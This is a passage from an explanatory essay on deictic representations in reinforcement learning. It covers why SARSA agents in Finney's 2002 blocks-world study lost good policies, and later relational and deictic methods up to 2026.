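Trying to pick up a covered block fails and leaves everything as it was. The agent then goes back to its policy and looks up, so the attempt is worth

−0.2 + 0.9 × 1.187 = 0.868

Each of these values is correct. An agent that knew whether the block was covered would look up in one case and pick up in the other. But this agent has the same view in both cases, so each of its Q-values is an average over its visits. If a share p of the visits are to a covered block, the averages are

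Q(look up) = 1.187p + 1.7(1 − p)

Q(pick up) = 0.868p + 2.0(1 − p)

The second is higher whenever p is below about 48%. An agent that follows the good policy perfectly reaches this view twice per trial, once with the block covered and once with it clear, so p is 50% and the value of looking up is higher by only 0.009. With a learning rate of 0.1, a Q-value mostly reflects the last ten or twenty times the agent tried the action, and in so few samples the share of covered blocks can easily fall below 48%. The agent then begins to pick up without looking.

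The values change again once it does. An agent that keeps trying to lift a covered block fails every time, so the value of this behavior is −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2.0.

| Policy the agent follows afterwards | Action now | Value if covered | Value if clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up first | Look up | 1.187 | 1.7 |
| Look up first | Pick up | 0.868 | 2.0 |
| Pick up at once | Look up | 1.43 | 1.7 |
| Pick up at once | Pick up | −2.0 | 2.0 |

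Under the new policy, looking up is better whenever p is above 0.3/3.73, or about 8%. (The digitized text of the thesis has 1% here, which doesn't match its formulas and may be a scanning error.) An agent stuck on a covered block soon passes this threshold, so it goes back to looking up, and the cycle starts again.

The result depends heavily on the discount factor, which was 0.9 in all the experiments, close to the worst case. Finney notes that at just under 0.89, picking up looks better even when p is 50%, so the agent is certain to abandon the good policy. By the same formulas, a factor of 0.99 would lower the threshold from 48% to about 36%, and the good policy would survive over a much wider range of p.

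Finney also tried a Monte Carlo method on the hand-built tree. After each trial, it sets each Q-value to the average of all the returns the agent has received for that action. The agents took much longer to find the optimal policy. They kept it far better, but still occasionally reverted to bad policies. This fits the explanation, because an average of all past returns responds less to a run of luck but still mixes the two cases.

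The figure of 0.868 is misleading because it is the value of trying the pick-up once and then returning to the good policy. If the agent changes its action for this view, it changes it every time it has that view, and the resulting policy is worth −2.0 when the block is covered. The calculation would be sound if the agent's input were Markov. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) describes the same mismatch in general terms, explaining that Q-learning treats the agent's summary of its past as Markov even when it isn't.

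Perkins (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs based on Action Values and Stochastic Optimization*, redefined an action's value to deal with this. The agent takes the action every time it makes the observation, instead of once, and the value counts the reward from the first time onward. In the blocks task, the green block is always covered when the agent first looks at it. Measured from that first look, picking up would be worth −2.0 and looking up 1.187, so the lead would grow from 0.009 to more than 3.

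### What deixis had to do with it

The instability does not require deixis, although Finney put the main conclusion of the thesis under the heading "Deixis Breaks Value-Based RL Techniques". In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) construct a tiny problem in which the agent chooses once between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth 2. The learner has to give the first state on each path the same value as the second state on the other path. Whichever path the agent is taking, it estimates a higher value for the other, so it switches forever. If the rewards come in a different order along the paths, the agent settles permanently on the worse path.

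Young and Sutton trace this to a general mismatch. The learner makes its values accurate for the states that its current policy visits, but uses the values of other states to decide whether to change that policy. They find the same behavior in methods that learn from complete returns, which is consistent with the occasional relapses in Finney's Monte Carlo runs. According to *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), such oscillations are typical of temporal-difference methods, which include SARSA, and often appear in problems with only a few states.

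Deixis makes this general weakness hard to avoid. Whitehead and Ballard's agent could avoid ambiguous views, but an agent that acts through its focus has to look at the green block to pick it up. The focus also adds a hidden variable that the full-propositional agent doesn't have, and random actions keep changing it. The difficulty of exploration is therefore the cause of failure most specific to the deictic design, but the modified actions removed much of that difficulty without giving the agent a full view of the table.

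Control over attention can help even a simple learner. Crook (2006), in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, studied agents that choose each action from the current observation alone, and gave them extra actions that changed what they perceived. Some could then learn an adequate policy where none had existed before, and did so more reliably than agents using U-Tree or Whitehead and Ballard's method. This is consistent with the results from the modified action set, where the deictic agents caught up once they had a workable policy that didn't depend on memory.

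## After 2002: relational rules, later deictic methods and the paper's reputation

Finney and colleagues doubted that better tuning would rescue the deictic agents. They conclude in the conference paper that neither the deictic representation nor the full list of blocks seems likely to succeed in the long run, because both force a world of objects and relations into a fixed set of attributes. They mention one repair that would have kept the rest of the design, replacing SARSA with Perkins's method. That method was known to converge, but nobody knew whether it would converge to a good policy in this task.

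They then propose three larger changes. The first is direct policy search, which adjusts the policy itself instead of estimating Q-values, so ambiguous views do less damage. Kaelbling had worked on a version of this in 1999, in which the policy is a small controller with a few memory states. But such a search can get stuck on a mediocre policy, and the designer has to know roughly what form a good policy takes.

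Another option was to keep the deictic view and learn a model of how the world changes, including the parts the agent can't see. The agent would use the model to track hidden facts, such as whether the red block is still on the green one, and learn which action to take given its current estimate of those facts. The "more drastic" option was to switch to relational representations, perhaps keeping deictic expressions as names for individual objects.

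The group didn't expect variables alone to solve everything. Driessens and two colleagues had already combined the G algorithm with first-order trees, and poor early splits still hampered their learner. So the group planned to combine the last two options by learning a model, using it to estimate what is hidden, and describing the world relationally with deictic names for objects. Over the next five years, Kaelbling and two other MIT researchers, Hanna Pasula and Luke Zettlemoyer, carried out about half of this plan.

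### Rules that point

*Learning Probabilistic Relational Planning Rules* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2004) presented a program that learns rules for predicting what an action will do. This first version did not use deictic names. One example describes an unreliable robot arm. If X is on Y, nothing is on X and the hand is empty, then pickup(X, Y) succeeds with probability 0.7, drops X on the table with probability 0.2 and does nothing with probability 0.1.

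When Pasula and colleagues trained such rules in a world of four blocks and tested them in worlds of up to twenty, the predictions got no worse. The 2002 group had hoped to get this kind of transfer from deixis, but ordinary variables were enough.

However, a rule could mention only objects that appeared in the action. To pick up a block, the agent also had to name the object underneath, even though the choice of block already determined it. With twenty blocks and a table, pickup(X, Y) has 400 possible combinations of arguments, but in a world of neat stacks the arm could carry out at most twenty of them.

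Zettlemoyer, Pasula and Kaelbling (2005), in *Learning Planning Rules in Noisy Stochastic Worlds*, solved this with deictic references, a mechanism they adapted from Scott Benson's 1996 thesis at Stanford. The action now names only the block to pick up, and the rule finds the other objects by their relation to it. In one of their examples, the action is pickup(X), Y stands for the thing that X is on, Z stands for the table, and the rule applies when the hand is empty:

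| Probability | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | X is in the hand and Y is clear |
| 0.10 | X has fallen onto Z and Y is clear |
| 0.10 | Nothing changes |

Each reference must pick out exactly one object. If X rests on two blocks at once, "the thing that X is on" has no definite meaning and the rule doesn't apply. When no rule applies, or more than one does, the program uses a default rule, which gives only the probabilities of no change and of "noise", a change that the rules don't describe. Specific rules can also include a noise outcome for events such as a tower collapsing, which can end in too many ways to list.

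The program itself decides which references a rule needs. It searches for the set of rules with the best score, which is the log probability that the rules assign to the observed results, minus a penalty for each condition, reference and effect. *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2007) gives an example with three observations of the arm trying to put a block on block B1. Twice, B1 already has another block on it, and the held block lands on that upper block once and falls to the table once. The third time, B1 is clear and the held block lands on it.

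At the start, the only rule is the default one, which treats all three results as noise. Each gets a probability of 10⁻⁷, so the score is −21. The best first step is to add a rule that covers all three attempts and predicts two of the results (landing on B1 and falling to the table). This raises the score to −10.443. The rule still treats the landing on the upper block as noise because it cannot refer to that block.

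The program then adds a reference to the block on top of B1. The rule can now describe both attempts in which B1 was covered, but it no longer applies to the third, in which B1 was clear and had nothing on top of it. The score barely improves, to −10.102, but the program can now add a separate rule for clear blocks. This brings the score to −4.602, and the search stops. The reference gave the rule a name for the upper block and also separated covered blocks from clear ones, a distinction that the deictic agents of 2002 struggled to make.

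### The simulated blocks world

The main test used a physics simulation with twenty blocks of five sizes and five colors. Stacks could topple, and the gripper worked best on medium-sized blocks and couldn't hold the largest ones. Color made no difference. The program learned from up to about 1,000 examples of random actions taken in random arrangements. A planner then used the learned rules to look a few steps ahead and choose ten actions, with the average height of the blocks as its reward.

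Doing nothing earned a total of 9.2, and a person directing the gripper averaged 16.2. With the full set of rules, the planner came close to the person's score, even though the person could see the whole scene and the planner received only the sizes of the blocks and which block was on which.

When the researchers removed either noise outcomes or concepts such as the height of a stack from the method, the planner acted but earned about as much reward as it would have by doing nothing. Without deictic references, the program learned only a few very noisy rules, and the planner didn't act at all.

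Zettlemoyer and colleagues conclude that all three parts are essential, but the test of deictic references shows only that rules need some way to bring in other objects. Because pickup(X) names a single block, a rule without references can't mention the table or the block underneath. The test doesn't compare deictic references with the longer argument lists of 2004.

The 2007 article makes that comparison in two simpler worlds, where rules with deictic references predicted better than ordinary relational rules for three out of four actions. But Pasula and colleagues had also barred the deictic rules, and not the relational ones, from referring to individual objects by name. They attribute the advantage to this restriction, which keeps the program from fitting its rules to incidental features of particular objects.

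For the fourth action, walking, the deictic rules did worse once there was enough data. A driver who walks somewhere occasionally ends up at a random neighboring place instead. The deictic rules can't express "one of the neighboring places" because each reference must pick out exactly one object, but rules that name each place can.

These rules address several of the difficulties described in the 2002 paper. In the simulated blocks world, the blocks still have arbitrary names, as they did for the full-propositional agent, but no rule may use those names. Unlike a Q-value, a rule predicts only the immediate result of an action, which doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do next. The planner computes the long-term value afterwards.

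The method avoids the other difficulties by assumption. The agent sees every object, so it can't lose its focus and doesn't have to remember anything hidden. Zettlemoyer and colleagues call full observability a "very strong, and ultimately indefensible assumption" and list its removal among their highest priorities, but it was still future work in 2007. The agent also didn't have to explore, because the examples started from random arrangements, which could produce useful situations without a series of lucky actions.

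The pick-up action is also easier than the original 2002 version. The gripper comes down over the chosen block and closes on whatever it touches first, which is usually the top of the stack. This closely resembles the modified action that had let the deictic agents catch up. By 2007, deictic names had become a way to write compact rules about a visible world, and the agent no longer used them to decide where to look. The part of the plan that dealt with hidden state had not been carried out.

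A rule of this kind can also limit which objects are used in a prediction. *Learning structured transition models* (2018) describes rules that start from the object a robot pushes and add a few others by their relation to it, such as those on top of it or touching it. The prediction uses only these objects' properties, since objects far away or on the opposite side from the push are less likely to move.

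### Deixis without a focus

Two other groups returned to deictic representations in 2018. In *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Marom and Rosman (2018) also had the agent learn a model. They started from an existing framework that comes with proofs that the agent can learn efficiently, but it described the world by types of object, not by particular objects. In their version, the agent predicts what happens to one object from that object's relations to others. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for instance, where a player pushes boxes around a grid, whether a box moves depends on what is next to it.

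The agent could apply what it had learned to a new task without further training, which is what "zero-shot" means. According to the reviews that the NIPS 2018 conference published with the paper, a model learned on one Sokoban grid transferred to a larger one, and a model of a taxi world transferred to different numbers of passengers.

This method avoids the partial observability of the 2002 work because the agent knows the full state and the type of every object. It also addresses the exploration problem, because the agent uses its model to direct exploration rather than relying on random actions. The reviewers found the theory worthwhile, but one rated the practical significance "rather low" because such methods need a lot of prior knowledge and fail badly when their assumptions don't hold.

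The second method is closer to the 2002 experiment because it learns Q-values directly, without a model. Platt, Kohler and Gualtieri (2018), in *Deictic Image Mapping*, wanted a robot arm to transfer what it learned in one position to every other position. Their robot takes a picture of the table from above and considers every place where it could pick something up or put something down. It represents each of these actions by a small patch of the picture, centered on the place in question and turned to match the angle of the gripper. The robot then takes the action a with the highest value of

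Q(h, patch(a))

where h records whether the hand is open or closed and, if needed, the patches from recent actions. Putting a block to the left of another one looks the same in the patch wherever the two blocks are, so the robot has to learn its value only once.

This removes the moving focus used in the 2002 paper. The robot compares all the patches before it acts, so it needs no separate actions to look, and exploratory actions can't change what it will be able to see next.

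Platt and colleagues also prove that the best policy based on patches is the best policy for the full problem if two conditions hold. The patch and the chosen hand movement must be enough to predict whether the hand will end up open or closed, and the reward must depend only on information in the patches and the history. These conditions make the problem Markov for the robot, whereas no fixed window of history could make it Markov for the deictic agents.

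The drawback is a very large number of actions. In a simulated task where the robot had to line up two blocks, it could pick or place at any of 841 positions and 16 angles, for a total of 26,912 actions. Platt and colleagues trained it in eight stages, beginning with disks on a coarse grid. A standard deep Q-network that received the whole picture was getting almost no reward by the fourth stage, while the deictic version did well in all eight.

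Without the early stages, the deictic version could still learn the fourth stage but not the fifth, where the number of actions rises to about 1,200. The robot needed the kind of gradually harder lessons that Finney had imagined for a deictic agent.

The researchers then moved policies from simulation to a real arm. The arm stacked three cubes in 90% of 50 attempts and four cubes in 84%, and it dropped a cube into a previously unseen mug in 94%. The method's main weakness, an old one for deictic representations, is that the robot evaluates each action from a patch, so it responds poorly when the right choice depends on something outside that patch.

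### First-order trees in 2026

The group's suspicion that agents would eventually need relational learners has some recent support. *Object-Oriented Transition Modeling with Inductive Logic Programming* (Stella and Loguinov, 2026) presents TreeThink, a program that learns the rules of small grid games from a complete list of objects. For each type of object, attribute and action, it builds a decision tree whose tests contain variables. A tree that predicts how the player moves might test whether any wall is exactly one square to the player's right. This test is effectively deictic, though not called that, because it identifies the wall by its position relative to the player.

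TreeThink also avoids the endless growth of the 2002 trees. Unlike the G algorithm, it can replace a test once there is enough evidence that another one predicts better, and then regrow the branches below. It predicts the next state instead of future reward, so the correct prediction doesn't change when the policy does.

Stella and Loguinov trained TreeThink on 8×8 grids and found that its models were also correct on 32×32 grids. For comparison, they took a neural network design from 2016 and set its weights by hand so that it predicted every move in a maze game perfectly. When they trained networks of the same design and larger ones from random weights, none settled on such a solution. The best reached zero error on the small grids after about 340,000 observations, roughly 200 times as many as TreeThink needed, but was making errors again after about 770,000. On 16×16 grids, the trained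 networks almost always made very large errors.

The loss of a perfect solution resembles what happened with the deictic agents, which found a good policy and then lost it. Finney's explanation can't apply here because these networks weren't estimating Q-values and nothing was hidden from them. The experiment is better evidence for relational learning than for or against deictic attention, since TreeThink never has to choose where to look.

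### A published failure

There is little sign that the 2002 result influenced this later work. Zettlemoyer and colleagues don't cite it, although Kaelbling was an author of both papers. They justify deictic references by the useful abstractions and faster planning these allow. Platt and colleagues trace the idea to Whitehead and Ballard but don't mention the 2002 paper, the one systematic comparison of deictic and full representations. Stella and Loguinov don't cite it either. Three papers are a small sample, but one might expect these to mention the result.

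The paper is still an interesting test of whether failures are worth publishing. The usual argument for publishing them in machine learning is that researchers otherwise see only the successes, repeat each other's failed attempts, and have an incentive to report whatever beats a benchmark. The usual objection is that a failed method proves very little, because a program can fail from a bug, a badly chosen learning rate or too little training, and the next variant might have worked.

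The 2002 paper answers this objection better than a bare report of poor scores would. The same neural network method learned the task from the full list of blocks, so neither the task nor the method was hopeless. Finney and colleagues also say they wanted to understand the learning methods, not build a working demonstration, and they kept experimenting after the disappointing result. When they changed the pick-up action, the deictic agents caught up, which is much stronger evidence about a cause than the original failure. Their argument that no fixed window of history can always settle what the agent is looking at doesn't depend on the program's settings.

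The objection still has some force. Each curve averages only a few runs, and the conference paper alone doesn't rule out a poor choice of settings. Finney's later finding about the discount factor shows that this worry is reasonable. The title's claim that the thing they tried didn't work very well is suitably modest.

The paper was worth publishing by the standard of those who favor publishing failures, because many researchers believed that deictic representations would help a learning agent and hardly anyone had tested that belief. It is harder to show that publication saved anyone from repeating the attempt. The later deictic methods avoided a movable focus with a narrow view, but their authors give other reasons for their designs.
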